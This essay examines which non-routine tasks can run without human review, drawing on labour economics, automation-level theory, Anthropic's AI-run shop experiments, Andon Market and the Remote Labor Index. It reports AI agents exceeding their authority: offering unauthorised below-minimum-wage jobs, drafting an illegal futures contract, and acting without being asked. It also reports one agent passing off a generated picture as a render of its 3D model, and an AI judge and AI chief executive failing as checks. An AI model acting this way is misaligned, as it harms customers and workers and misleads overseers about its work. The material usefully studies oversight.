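# Running processes without humans: which non-routine cognitive tasks can responsibly be given to AI

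## Non-routine cognitive work and what "without humans" means

Non-routine cognitive work is mental work whose rules nobody can write down in full, such as diagnosing an illness, drafting a contract, negotiating with a supplier or running a team. For most of the history of computing, people did this work and used computers for calculation and record-keeping. AI systems built on large language models, which are trained on vast amounts of text, now do a good deal of it, and some organisations let them do it without anyone reviewing individual cases. Which tasks, if any, can responsibly be handled this way is partly a technical question and partly a question of who answers for mistakes. Most of the vocabulary for discussing these questions comes from labour economics and from the engineering of cockpits and control rooms.

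### Routine and non-routine tasks

Autor, Levy and Murnane (2003), in *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change*, set out to explain why industries that adopted computers also employed more college graduates. They divided jobs into tasks and asked which ones a computer could do. Their model of a computer was the Jacquard loom of 1801, which wove patterns from instructions on punched cards. Both machines carry out stored instructions quickly and exactly, but someone has to write the instructions first. A task is "routine" in this sense if a machine can do it by following explicit programmed rules, and "non-routine" if nobody understands the rules well enough to code them.

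A task can be routine in this sense and still be hard for people. In 2003, long calculations were routine, while reading scrawled handwriting on a cheque was non-routine, even though most adults do it without effort. Combining this distinction with the one between mental and manual work gives four kinds of task, and Autor and colleagues made a prediction for each.

| Kind of task | Examples | Expected effect of computers |
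|---|---|---|
| Routine cognitive | Record-keeping, calculation, the work of a bank teller | Computers largely replace people |
| Non-routine cognitive | Medical diagnosis, legal writing, selling, managing others | Computers make people more productive |
| Routine manual | Sorting, repetitive assembly | Machines largely replace people |
| Non-routine manual | Cleaning, truck driving | Little effect either way |

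The reasoning behind the first two rows fits into one equation:

Q = (L_R + C)^(1−β) × L_N^β, with β between 0 and 1

Q is output, L_R and L_N are the amounts of routine and non-routine labour, and C is computer capital. C is added to L_R, so a computer can replace a clerk, and the price of computing sets the clerk's wage. L_N multiplies the whole bracket, so every extra computer raises the value of an additional hour of non-routine work. For example, a lawyer with a better search tool writes a better brief. When computing gets cheaper, firms buy more of it, and workers move from routine tasks to non-routine ones.

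Autor and colleagues ranked American jobs by how much of each kind of task they contained, with the 1960 average at the 50th percentile. By 1998, the average for non-routine interactive tasks, such as persuading and managing, had risen to the 62nd percentile of the 1960 distribution, and the average for routine cognitive tasks had fallen to the 44th.

AI systems can now draft the brief itself, which puts them on the other side of the multiplication sign in the equation, next to L_N. With AI there, the model no longer implies that the lawyer gains.

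### Why the barrier held, and how it weakened

Non-routine work looked safe from automation because programmers need explicit rules to write a program, and experts cannot state the rules they follow. Autor and colleagues took this argument from the philosopher Michael Polanyi, who wrote in 1966 that "we can know more than we can tell". His example was that schooling in the theory of the motorcar cannot replace a driver's skill. Economists now call this Polanyi's paradox.

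Strictly, this is an obstacle to programming, not to machines in general, and there were already two ways round it in 2003. One was to change the task. Cash machines took over much of the bank teller's job although they could not verify a signature or make polite conversation. The other was to do without explicit rules. Autor and colleagues noted in a footnote that pattern-recognition software, such as neural networks, was being developed but had played little part in the computer revolution, and that speech recognition could follow short phrases but only the most rudimentary conversation.

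The approach in the footnote is the one that worked. A neural network starts with more or less arbitrary numerical settings. It produces an answer to an example, and a training procedure measures how far that answer is from the right one and shifts the settings slightly to reduce the error. After millions of examples, the network can do the task even though no one has ever stated how. A radiologist who could never fully explain how she spots a tumour can pass on part of that ability by labelling scans. Similarly, language models learn some of the unstated craft of legal or persuasive writing from the writing itself.

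The drawback of a trained network is that nobody has written down the rule it follows. An auditor can read a payroll program line by line and compare it with the tax tables, but a trained network offers no comparable text, so its users mostly have to judge it by its results. This makes verification, meaning the checking of finished work by a person or another machine, much more important.

### From "can it?" to "should it?"

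Whether computers should do non-routine work became a practical question only once they could do it. Lubars and Tan (2019), in *Ask not what AI can do, but what AI should do*, were among the first to ask the public. They collected 100 tasks, from medical diagnosis to cleaning the house, and asked American crowd workers how much of each they would hand over to AI. The scale had four steps: the person works alone, the person leads and the AI assists, the AI leads and asks the person for confirmation, or the AI does the whole task once it is assigned.

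People most often chose the second step and seldom chose full automation. On average, respondents did not favour full automation for any of the 100 tasks. That last result is weaker than it sounds, because each version of the survey had only about five answers per task and respondents disagreed a great deal (breaking up with a romantic partner was among the most contentious tasks), which pulls averages towards the middle. The survey also predates the language models now in use, though its finding about reasons is probably more durable. Respondents were more willing to delegate a task when they trusted the system's ability and its alignment with their values, but Lubars and Tan found no statistically significant link between willingness to delegate and how risky people thought the task was. If that holds more widely, public comfort is a poor guide to where a mistake would do the most damage.

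For a growing number of tasks, the machine's ability no longer decides whether AI should be given the work. Capability still matters, though some economists now define its limits by what can be measured instead of what can be codified.

### Delegation and the loop

Delegation means handing over a task with the authority to act on it, while someone remains answerable for the result. A manager who tells an assistant to settle refunds is delegating, whereas asking for a draft refund letter is only asking for help. Economists use the looser term "automation". *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Work* (National Academies, 2025) applies it to any task that passes from workers to machines, and uses "augmentation" for technology that lets workers do their work better or do things they could not do before. Neither term specifies who may act without asking.

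Engineers worked on that problem long before language models. In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) sought an objective basis for deciding which functions of a system to automate, and how far. They divided work into gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Each can be anywhere from fully manual to fully automatic, so a system may gather and analyse information by itself but leave the choice of action to a person.

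The paper describes ten levels of automation for the choice of action. At level 1 the computer offers no help. At level 5 it carries out its own suggestion if a person approves. At level 6 the person has a limited time to veto before the computer goes ahead, and at level 7 the computer acts and then informs the person. At level 10 it decides everything and ignores the person.

The popular phrases are rough labels for stretches of this scale:

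- **Human in the loop:** a person must approve each case before it takes effect, as at level 5.
- **Human on the loop:** the system acts by itself while a person monitors it and can step in, as at levels 6 and 7.
- **Human out of the loop:** the system acts, and nobody is in a position to intervene in the individual case.

Many writers use the phrases far more loosely than this. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, quote a typical definition of "human in the loop" that requires only human input "at some level", and call it practically meaningless. They trace the image to diagrams of remotely controlled machines, in which signals ran from sensors to a controller and instructions ran back to the motors. A system that approves loans has no such return path. In aviation research, being "out of the loop" described a pilot who had lost track of what the aircraft was doing, which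 can happen to someone sitting at the controls. *Humanwashing* criticizes "human in the loop" for reassuring the public without specifying what the person sees, when she can intervene, or whether her intervention changes anything.

That criticism of how companies and regulators talk seems right. It is less of a reason to drop the terms if they refer to something one can check, namely whether a case can take effect before a person approves it.

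### Four things "without humans" can mean

When a pipe bursts and a householder makes an insurance claim for a ruined floor, a person or a system has to collect the photographs and the policy, estimate the damage, decide what to pay and send the money. "The insurer handles claims without humans" could describe four different arrangements for doing this.

"Without humans" might mean that no human does the work. For example, an AI system collects the information, estimates the loss and proposes a payment, and a claims handler reads the file and presses "approve". This still has a human in the loop, because the handler must approve the payment, even if they have only ninety seconds per file. The handler may still miss errors because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when there is evidence that it is wrong.

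"Without humans" might mean that an insurer sends out a payment or refusal before any employee has seen the case. The insurer may still examine a sample of files the next month and correct the system, but that is too late to stop a mistake in a claim already decided.

"Without humans" might mean that no person sets the goal. The system would then decide whether the claims department should pay fairly or as little as possible, which kinds of damage to cover, and when to suspect fraud. An insurer that automates every payment is still far from this if its managers write the policy terms and decide what counts as a good outcome.

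"Without humans" might also mean that nobody answers for the result. A householder is wrongly refused and finds that no one has to give reasons, reverse the decision or compensate her. This can happen even in a fully staffed office, and a fully automatic process can avoid it if a named manager is liable and appeals go to someone with the power to pay.

From here on, a human-less process is one that combines the first two. No person handles, approves or checks an individual case before its outcome takes effect, though people may set the process's goals and answer for it. The definition applies case by case, so if the insurer's system pays small claims at once and passes large ones to a handler, the process is human-less only for the small claims.

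### How much people already hand over

The best public figures come from Anthropic (2026), which makes the Claude models. Its Economic Index classes conversations as "augmented" when the user works with the model and "automated" when the user hands it a task. On Anthropic's consumer site, 56% of conversations were augmented and 41% automated in January 2025. Automation was briefly ahead in August, but by November the split was 52% augmented to 45% automated. The augmented share was 53% in February 2026, according to the trade news site PPC Land. So as the models improved rapidly over a year, the balance in ordinary chat moved only a few points.

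The 45% overstates full delegation, though, because "automated" includes exchanges in which the user asks for an edited email and then asks for a more casual version (Anthropic, 2026, June edition of the index). The narrower category, in which a user gives an instruction and Claude completes the task with minimal back-and-forth, made up 32% of conversations in November 2025. Most of these still involve a human, since the user may well read the result before using it.

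The largest shift is also outside chat. Businesses that build Claude into their own software use it mainly in automated ways, although the automated share fell sharply in the February 2026 data (Anthropic, 2026, March edition). The June edition shows large differences between products. A blog post takes a median of 13 rounds of back-and-forth in chat and in Cowork, Anthropic's tool for office tasks. In Claude Code, its programming tool, the median session that produces a blog post contains a single human prompt. Claude Code is an AI agent, a system that pursues a goal over many steps and uses tools such as a browser or a code editor.

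Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined a sample of nearly a million actions by agents running on Claude. It found that 73% appeared to have a human in the loop in some way and 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. The 73% is based on a generous standard, since any form of human involvement counted, and Claude itself classified the actions.

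In the same research, Claude Code users moved from being in the loop to being on the loop as they gained experience. New users let it run without approving any individual step in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users.

The tasks given to AI are also getting longer. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) examines the use of Codex, OpenAI's agent for coding and other work. It reports that the share of individual users who had given Codex at least one task that would take a person more than eight hours grew nearly tenfold in the first half of 2026. At some point, reading what agents produce becomes the problem. Anthropic has rebuilt its work around AI and is hardly typical. *How employment is changing at Anthropic*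 (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that agents' hours there outnumbered employees' by 6 to 1 in August 2026, and that even non-technical staff would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents produced.

### The two questions and the main camps

If people can't read everything, someone has to choose what goes unread. The debate about that choice concerns when a task can responsibly run with no person doing it or checking each case, and which parts of the work people still do better. Whether people do a task better doesn't settle whether it can run without them. A good claims handler might judge a small claim slightly better than software does, but the householder might still prefer an instant payment to a three-week wait. Software might also be better than the handler on average, but make occasional errors so costly that the insurer needs a person to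 check its decisions first.

Defenders of human control want a person to approve any decision that seriously affects someone's life, and the strictest of them would ban fully autonomous AI. Advocates of full automation would remove people wherever the machine makes fewer mistakes, since a human check takes time and can make the result worse. Designers of human-centred AI reject the trade-off between automation and human control, and try to build tools that do more of the work while giving users more control over it. Others decide task by task, mainly by how reliably someone can verify the work and by its reversibility, meaning how fully and easily someone can undo a wrong action.

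## A shop managed by an AI

A shopkeeper decides what to stock, what to charge, whom to hire and which customers to refuse. None of these decisions is especially hard by itself, but they affect one another and go on for months, so a shop is a reasonable test of whether an AI agent can take over a whole job. Andon Labs, a start-up in San Francisco, has set up several small businesses and handed them to AI models. Its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) states that the aim is to expose safety problems before they can cause widespread harm.

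In Andon Labs' earlier test, Vending-Bench, a language model runs a simulated vending-machine business. The company designed it to show whether models can work sensibly for days or weeks without anyone stepping in. Real customers are harder to simulate, particularly those who try to trick the shopkeeper for fun, and in 2025 Andon Labs and Anthropic moved the test into Anthropic's office.

### Project Vend: the first month

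The shop was a small refrigerator with some baskets on top and an iPad for self-checkout. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes how Claude Sonnet 3.7, under the name Claudius, ran it for about a month. Claudius had instructions to make a profit and would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. It could search the web, keep notes, change prices and talk to customers on Slack, an office messaging service. Andon Labs' staff restocked the fridge for an hourly fee. They also acted as the wholesaler, without telling Claudius.

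Claudius lost money, mostly because it was too obliging. One employee asked for a cube of tungsten, a very dense metal, as a joke, and others followed. Claudius quoted prices for the cubes without checking what they cost, and it lost the most when it bought a large batch and sold it for less than it had paid. It also gave discount codes to anyone who argued for one. When an employee pointed out that a 25% staff discount made little sense if 99% of the customers were staff, Claudius agreed and said it would abolish the codes, but it was offering them again within days. It missed easy profits too. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online, Claudius replied that it would keep the request in mind.

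Some of the failures were stranger. For a while, Claudius told customers to send payments to an account that did not exist. At the end of March, it described a conversation with a nonexistent Andon Labs employee, and the next morning it promised to deliver orders in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. Anthropic never worked out what triggered this behavior.

Anthropic concluded that it would not hire Claudius, but attributed many of the mistakes to missing tools and loose instructions. It expected better tools and clearer instructions to help a good deal, and tested this in the second phase.

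### Phase two: better tools and a chief executive

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), published that December, reports on the second phase. Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later Sonnet 4.5 replaced the older model. Claudius got a customer database, a web browser and a stock system that always displayed what it had paid for each item. It could now also send payment links to collect the money before placing an order. In phase one it had answered requests immediately with a low price and an optimistic delivery date. Its instructions now required it to research both first. Prices went up and waits got longer, but the quotes were realistic.

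The business improved a lot. Weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared, and Claudius opened branches in New York and London. Anthropic counts the compulsory procedure among the most useful changes, but its effect is hard to isolate because the team kept altering the set-up. Customers had also begun to tire of pestering Claudius for discounts, so the improvement doesn't necessarily mean that it had become better at resisting them.

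The least successful addition was a second AI agent, Seymour Cash, which became chief executive, set sales targets and had to approve financial decisions. Discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half. However, Cash refused more than a hundred customer requests for lenient treatment but approved about eight times as many. Refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and these cost the shop all the revenue from a sale, whereas a discount costs only part of it. Anthropic suspects that the shop made money in spite of its chief executive. Cash and Claudius ran on the same underlying model and had many of the same blind spots, so Cash's approval was a poor substitute for an independent check. A third agent, which designed and ordered branded merchandise, was more successful, and Anthropic thinks this was partly because its job was clearly separate from Claudius's.

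Agents that talk to one another also create work for the people supervising them. Anthropic's staff sometimes came in to find that Cash and Claudius had spent the night exchanging messages about "eternal transcendence". At the start-up HurumoAI, every employee except the founder was an AI agent. In Briefly's *All of My Employees Are AI Agents, and So Are My Executives*, the founder recalls a call from his chief technology officer, an agent he had created. The call implied that his agents were holding conversations he knew nothing about and deciding to do things he had not asked for.

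### Mistakes that better tools did not fix

Several of the errors that remained in Project Vend were legal. An engineer proposed that the shop lock in the price of onions for January. Cash drew up terms for 400 pounds at $0.65 a pound, with the two sides settling any difference from the market price in cash. A 1958 US law bans onion futures contracts like this one. Neither agent flagged this, and both were ready to go ahead until another employee told them. When someone reported shoplifting, Claudius tried to hire them as a security officer for $10 an hour. This was well below California's minimum wage, and Claudius had no authority to employ anyone.

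The disputed election happened before Cash took office. Staff were voting on a name for the new chief executive, and one employee claimed, with no evidence, that his whole part of the organisation had voted for "Big Dawg". Claudius believed him. Another suggestion changed this to "Big Mihir", after a member of staff called Mihir, and Claudius then announced that Mihir himself had won the post of chief executive. The people overseeing the project had to take back control from him.

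When the office pranks slowed down, Anthropic lent the system to the newsroom of the *Wall Street Journal*. The reporters talked the agent into giving away its entire stock and bankrupted it, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

Anthropic suspects that many of these problems come from training models to be helpful, which makes them do business like a friend who wants to be nice. That explanation fits the discounts and the onions, but it fits the election less well, because believing an unsupported claim about votes is more credulous than kind. Whatever the cause, an AI shopkeeper that does well with honest customers and badly with dishonest ones still needs someone it can ask for help.

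### Andon Market

By the spring of 2026, Andon Labs considered vending machines too easy for the best models, according to its launch announcement in FeedBagel's *Andon Labs Gives AI Control of San Francisco Retail Store*. It leased a shop in Cow Hollow, an expensive part of San Francisco, for three years at $7,500 a month. It then put an agent called Luna in charge, with a budget of $100,000, a company payment card and access to the web. Luna's job was to set up a profitable business there. The store, Andon Market, opened in April.

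Luna chose the branding, stock, prices and opening hours, found builders and a muralist, and hired staff. According to Vedomosti's *ИИ научился увольнять* (2026), about a hundred people answered its advertisements, and it interviewed 20 of them in calls of 5 to 15 minutes, during which Luna did most of the talking. The attendants earn $22 to $24 an hour, according to Spider's Web's *Jedyny taki sklep na świecie. Żabka Nano przy tym się chowa* (2026). They open the shop, stock the shelves, greet customers and take instructions from Luna over Slack.

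The result looks like a shop, though an odd one. Luna ordered 1,000 disposable toilet-seat covers for the staff bathroom and put the other 999 on sale. It kept ordering candles. It tried to hire a painter in Afghanistan, apparently after getting stuck near the top of a list of countries. According to The Next Web's *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (2026), it lost the staff rota the day after opening and emailed everyone to ask whether somebody could come in. Spider's Web reports that mistakes in the rota closed the shop for several days.

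Two psychiatrists from a Boston hospital, John Torous and Jill Noorily, tried to buy two mugs there in June. The shop has no price tags, and customers order by telephone from Luna, but Luna was offline. The attendant could not take any payment because nobody had authorised it. Any human manager would have given an assistant that authority before leaving them in charge of a shop. The purchase took about two weeks of emails, with failed payment links and contradictory instructions, and the mugs arrived broken.

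Luna has also lost a lot of money. It was down about $13,000 by late April and calculated that it needed to earn about $500 a day to break even, according to bzh.life's *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*. Rent alone is about $250 a day. Luna predicted a profit within three months, which the founders rightly told KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* was unlikely. The balance fell from $100,000 in March to $61,186 five months later, according to NDTV's *For The First Time, AI Boss Fires Human Employee At US Store*. At that rate the rest would last about eight more months, with nearly two years still to run on the lease. The balance is only a rough measure of performance, since some of the money was spent on fitting out the shop and on stock it may yet sell. But there is little sign of a recovery. Judging by Slashdot's headline, a reporter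 who visited in September found no customers and nothing useful to buy.

### The forgotten handbook

In August, Andon Labs announced that, as far as it knew, Luna had become the first AI boss to fire a human employee. Luna had finished writing a staff handbook six days before it hired the worker. The handbook called for a formal warning after three unexcused late arrivals within 30 days, and dismissal if the lateness continued. The worker arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts, and once opened the shop 68 minutes late when working alone. Luna recorded only 6 of the 17 late arrivals, according to TechFeed, a Japanese news site. In a post quoted in The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026), Andon Labs wrote that the handbook had "disappeared" from Luna's memory.

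What happened next matters for the claim that an AI fired someone. Profil's *ИИ-агент впервые уволил человека* retells the management logs in some detail:

1. An Andon Labs employee suggested that Luna find and read the handbook.
2. Luna noticed the pattern of lateness and recommended a formal warning.
3. The employee replied that people had already had several formal talks with the worker in person, that something seemed to go wrong on every shift, and that Luna should consider whether the shop was the right place for this worker.
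4. Luna recommended dismissal.
5. Staff at Andon Labs reviewed the recommendation and carried it out.

Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, admitted that the third step was a leading question. Luna's first answer was defensible under the handbook, which puts a formal warning before dismissal, because Luna had evidently lost track of any earlier warnings. (The Next Web reports that Luna itself had issued warnings and arranged extra training over several months, which makes the lapse worse.) So the person who asked the question contributed at least as much to the outcome as Luna did.

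Some press accounts give 27 late arrivals instead of 17. According to LobsterBlog, 27 is the number of times Luna told any late employee "no worries", so that figure seems to cover the whole staff. The dismissed worker's record is 17 of 23. Press accounts also name different models, because "Luna" is a job and Andon Labs has changed the model that does it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 ran the shop in the spring. Andon Labs' announcement, reproduced by NDTV, names Claude Opus 4.8 as the model at the time of the dismissal.

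By July Luna was running on Claude Fable 5 and was still lenient. An employee warned Luna of a half-hour delay, went silent, and opened the shop 91 minutes late. Luna logged "no issue", according to News Anyway's *Luna AI Firing Decision Exposes the Passivity Problem at AI-Run Stores* (2026). Andon Labs replayed the dismissal with seven leading models and concluded that most would have made the same decision as Luna. If the replays included the same prompts, they show that models will recommend dismissal when a person steers them towards it, but not whether any of the seven would have noticed the lateness unprompted, which Luna failed to do.

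Petersson takes some comfort from this, because he says a human boss would probably have fired the worker much sooner. One of the remaining attendants told a reporter he agreed that the AI was lenient, but he described working for an AI as disgusting and said he was there because he needed a job. Petersson doubts that the leniency will last, as developers increasingly train models to pursue goals ruthlessly.

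### Which parts of management the AI did well

**Sourcing** went best. Even the first Claudius quickly found two suppliers of a Dutch chocolate milk that someone had asked for, and by phase two Claudius was sourcing goods reliably. Deciding what was worth buying went less well, as the toilet-seat covers suggest. Customers in Anthropic's office mostly told Claudius what they wanted, but Luna, on a shopping street, had to guess what would sell and chose candles.

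**Pricing** improved the most, because once the stock system displayed the cost of each item, staying above cost was only arithmetic. That prevents the shop from selling at a loss, but it doesn't ensure that anyone will pay its prices, such as the $28 Andon Market charges for a mug.

**Remembering its own rules** was the worst of the five, and better models have not obviously helped. A language model can process only a limited amount of text at a time, so an agent that works for months has to keep notes and look things up. Luna's handbook still existed, and Luna found it as soon as someone told it to look, but nothing had prompted it to look before then. The rule, "three unexcused late arrivals in 30 days", is about as explicit as a rule can be. Applying it is a routine task in the terms of Autor and colleagues, and an ordinary program connected to a time clock could have flagged the worker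 at the third offence. Luna managed the non-routine task of writing a sensible policy but failed to apply it, which is the kind of work computers have done well for decades. This failure looks fixable, as Anthropic's success with compulsory procedures also suggests.

Claudius was much better at **refusing requests** that were sensitive or harmful than at refusing people who wanted a discount, a refund or a title. It turned down orders for sensitive items and would not explain how to make harmful substances, even when employees tried hard to get it to misbehave. Developers train models to refuse such requests, whereas a request for a discount looks like an ordinary chance to be helpful.

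**Legal compliance** was poor, which is easy to overlook because both agents backed down at once when a person told them about the law. Such an agent is safe only if somebody is there to correct it. The same concern applies to pay at Andon Market, where Luna offered its female employees $2 an hour less than the man it hired, according to the business magazine Success. With so few staff, the gap might reflect experience or bargaining, but an employer has to be able to give the reason.

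### Whether the shop was ever a human-less process

Fortune (2026) reports that Petersson describes Andon Labs' businesses as having zero human "decision-makers". *On Running a Real Business*, an Andon Market blog post in Luna's name, describes a little less autonomy. Luna makes dozens of decisions a day on orders, prices and schedules, most of them without human input, but refers others to "the Board" when a tool breaks or the strategy is unclear, according to the post. Luna's record-keeping is not a strong guarantee that this account is accurate, but the account is roughly consistent with what outsiders have reported.

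People did a great deal nonetheless:

- They signed the lease, obtained the permits and put up the money.
- They stocked the shelves, served customers and delivered goods.
- They employed the staff formally and sorted out their pay, including when Luna cancelled a shift.
- They pointed out mistakes, such as a logo that Luna had printed barely larger than a pea.
- They watched for trouble. A monitoring system compares Luna's behaviour with its instructions and alerts Andon Labs' staff, who can step in over Slack.
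- They reminded Luna of its own policy, and carried out the dismissal.

Some of this is physical work, such as stacking shelves, which a human manager also relies on other people to do. Legal standing is a more serious limit. At a café that Andon Labs opened in Stockholm, many suppliers asked for BankID, a digital identity that only a person can hold. Vedomosti reports that the agent in charge chose an electricity company because it did not ask for BankID, and signed a three-year contract without looking for the cheapest supplier.

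Whether the process was human-less depends on the kind of decision.

| Decision | Did a person act first? |
|---|---|
| Prices and discounts, Project Vend | No |
| Purchases, Project Vend | Yes. In phase two Anthropic withheld a payment tool so that Claudius had to check with someone |
| Purchases, Andon Market | Mostly no. Luna had a corporate card |
| Staff rotas, Andon Market | Mostly no |
| Hiring, Andon Market | In part. Luna chose the staff and Andon Labs employed them |
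| Dismissal, Andon Market | Yes, both before and after the recommendation |

So the shop as a whole never ran without humans, although the AI made a large share of its daily decisions without them. This division is sensible because a bad order of toilet-seat covers wastes some money, but the shop can sell or return them, while losing a job is much harder to undo. Andon Labs chose the division deliberately and holds that nobody's livelihood should depend on an AI's judgement alone.

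Luna set the staff rotas by itself, and its mistakes closed the shop for days. This would normally cost hourly workers their wages, but Andon Market's staff have guaranteed pay, so the company bears the loss. If an ordinary shop used the same software without guaranteeing pay, its staff would lose wages when the same mistakes happened.

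## Freelance projects done from start to finish by AI

A freelance commission is easier to judge than the management of a shop because it has a clear end, when the client accepts the delivered files or sends them back. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) uses such commissions to measure how much paid computer work AI agents can do from start to finish. The index is a joint project of the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit research group, and Scale AI, a company that produces training data and tests models.

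### How the index works

The team bought finished work from experienced freelancers on Upwork, an online marketplace, and added some projects from elsewhere. After cleaning, 240 projects remained, including product animations, building plans, pieces of music, web games and data dashboards. Each has a written brief, the input files the professional worked from, and the files the professional delivered. The median project took 11.5 hours and cost $200. The averages are much higher, at 28.9 hours and $633, because a few projects are very large.

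An AI agent gets the brief, the input files and an instruction not to ask questions. Three human judges then compare its work with the professional's and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept it. The automation rate is the share of projects on which the AI's work passes, which means it is at least as good as the professional's. The judges compare the work as a whole because the team had tried detailed checklists and found that a design could satisfy every item and still look amateurish.

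The judges agreed with one another 94.4% of the time, but judges who reject almost everything will agree most of the time anyway. The rechecks are more convincing. The team re-examined every AI success, and two authors rejudged a random sample of 50 comparisons and found no work that the judges had wrongly rejected.

The choice of projects biases the score in both directions. Mazeika and colleagues left out work that requires talking to the client or being part of a team, so even an agent that scored 100% might be a poor substitute for a freelancer. They also left out most writing because AI could already do much of it, which makes the score lower than it would be for remote work in general.

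### From 2.5% to 21%

In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, succeeded on six of the 240 projects, or 2.5%. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports much better results from mid-2026: 6.3% for GPT-5.5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 15.8% for Claude Fable 5. Some press reports give 16.1% for Fable 5, but that figure covers only the 218 projects that could be evaluated before the US government restricted access to the model, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. The 15.8% is consistent with 38 successes out of all 240.

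Newer models have since overtaken Fable 5. By late October 2026, the leaderboard at Scale Labs, Scale AI's research arm, had Claude Opus 5.5 at 21.25%, GPT-6 Astra one project behind at 20.83%, and Claude Fable 5.1 at 17.92%.

Some of the rise comes from better working conditions. In 2025 agents typically had an hour per project, and an average attempt cost $2.34. By mid-2026 they had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional programs and a budget of $50, or $150 for Fable 5. A second AI agent also criticised each draft, which the first then revised. More time and software alone don't seem to explain much of the improvement. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, Brand and Burnham (2026) note that Claude Opus 4.5 already had a longer time limit and more software but scored only about 4%.

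Even at a 21% success rate, a client who used the best agent's work on these projects without checking it would get unacceptable results about four times in five.

### What people still do better

Mazeika and colleagues sorted the faults in roughly 400 evaluations of the 2025 agents. About 46% of the deliverables were of poor quality, 36% were incomplete, 18% had corrupt or unusable files and 15% were inconsistent. Some deliverables had more than one of these faults. Some videos ran for eight seconds when the client had asked for eight minutes. In one set of pictures, the same house looked different from one view to the next.

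The table combines their findings with examples that the Center for AI Safety published in 2026. The middle column mostly describes the 2025 agents, so it would probably be longer now.

| Field | AI has matched the professional | People still do better |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | Sound effects for a game, separating vocals from the backing, joining voice-overs to music | Transcribing music |
| Pictures | Advertisements, logos | Sets of pictures that must show the same object |
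| Video | | Animated advertisements, product demonstrations |
| Buildings and products | | Dimensioned floor plans, detailed 3D models |
| Games | | Professional-looking graphics, playtesting in real time |
| Text and data | Reports, collecting data from websites, interactive charts | |

In most successful projects, the agent could write the text or code directly, or get a picture or sound from a generator in one step. Failed projects tend to have many parts that must fit together, and their faults only become visible when someone opens the file and explores it. Mazeika and colleagues attribute many failures to agents' inability to check their work and fix mistakes, particularly in architecture, games and web development.

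In one architecture project, for example, the client supplies a scanned floor plan of an apartment from the land register, photographs of the bathroom and some measurements. The brief asks for three bathroom designs, with a wall-hung toilet in a fixed position. Each design must include a 3D model, at least three renders (realistic images computed from the model) and samples of the finishes. The client also wants six furniture layouts for the apartment. For the best one, the designer must add plans for the lighting, sockets, floor finishes and toilet installation. The original plan is metric, but the furniture layouts have to be in feet and inches. The professional reported 22 hours of work.

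GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture of a bathroom, made with an image generator. The accompanying 3D model was a misshapen, untextured block that could not have produced the picture. A render is supposed to show what the designed room will look like, and a client who saw only the picture might approve it and discover the problem when the builder asked for the model. Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 produced more accurate floor plans and more detailed models. Fable 5's were the best of the three, but the Center for AI Safety judged that a client would still not accept them as finished work.

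Fable 5 also came close on a ring design. The client wanted a new model of an engagement ring, with a pointed marquise-cut stone instead of its rectangular emerald-cut one. Fable 5's version was far better than those of earlier models, but on closer inspection the prongs holding the stone were crude and rounded.

### Why length is a poor guide

Some researchers measure AI by its "time horizon", the length of task, in human working time, that a model can reliably complete. This assumes that tasks that take people longer are also harder for AI. The Center for AI Safety accepts that assumption for coding and tested it on the index by grouping the projects by how long the professional had worked on them. The success rate stayed flat or rose slightly as the hours increased.

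Each group contains few successes, since even Fable 5 had only about 38 in total. The data are therefore better evidence against a steep fall than for a real rise. Still, the absence of a fall is plausible, because human hours measure several things at once. Some jobs take a person hours of drawing or typing that software can do in minutes, as with much digital art and code. Others are quick for a person with the right skill but beyond current agents, such as transcribing music from a recording or testing a game that requires fast reactions.

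A client would therefore do better to choose jobs for AI by what the finished work consists of and whether the agent can inspect it properly before delivery, rather than giving it the two-hour jobs and keeping the forty-hour jobs for people. For the same reason, the move towards longer tasks among Codex users is not reckless in itself, though coding is the field where length does predict difficulty. Length still matters when a project fails, because a client who rejects a forty-hour project has to commission forty hours of work again.

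### An AI judge that was too generous

Human judges are slow and expensive, so the Center for AI Safety built an AI agent to do the judging. This automated judge opened both sets of files in the appropriate programs, inspected them and decided whether a client would accept the AI's work. The team adjusted the judge's strictness on four older agents until its overall pass rate matched the human judges' rate of 3.3%. Then they applied it to two newer models that had not been used in the adjustment.

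| Model | Passed by human judges | Passed by the AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| Four older agents, combined | 3.3% | About 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% |
| Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% |

If a company relied on this judge as the only check on 100 such projects by GPT-5.5, the judge would approve about 18 of them, of which human judges would accept at most six. At least two-thirds of the work that reached clients would therefore be bad.

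The Center's explanation is that judging a project requires much the same skills as doing it. A judge has to open a 3D model in professional software, rotate it and notice what is wrong, and current agents do this poorly. An AI judge that can't operate the software reliably will miss a faked bathroom render because the picture looks fine. The shop in Anthropic's office had a similar problem when an AI chief executive approved the decisions of an AI shopkeeper that ran on the same model.

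The way the team set the judge's strictness probably made things worse. The older agents often delivered work with glaring faults, which are easy to catch. A judge can get the right pass rate on such work without being able to spot the subtle faults that newer models make more often. If so, a company that tests its automated checker on last year's model and then upgrades the model no longer has evidence that the checker works.

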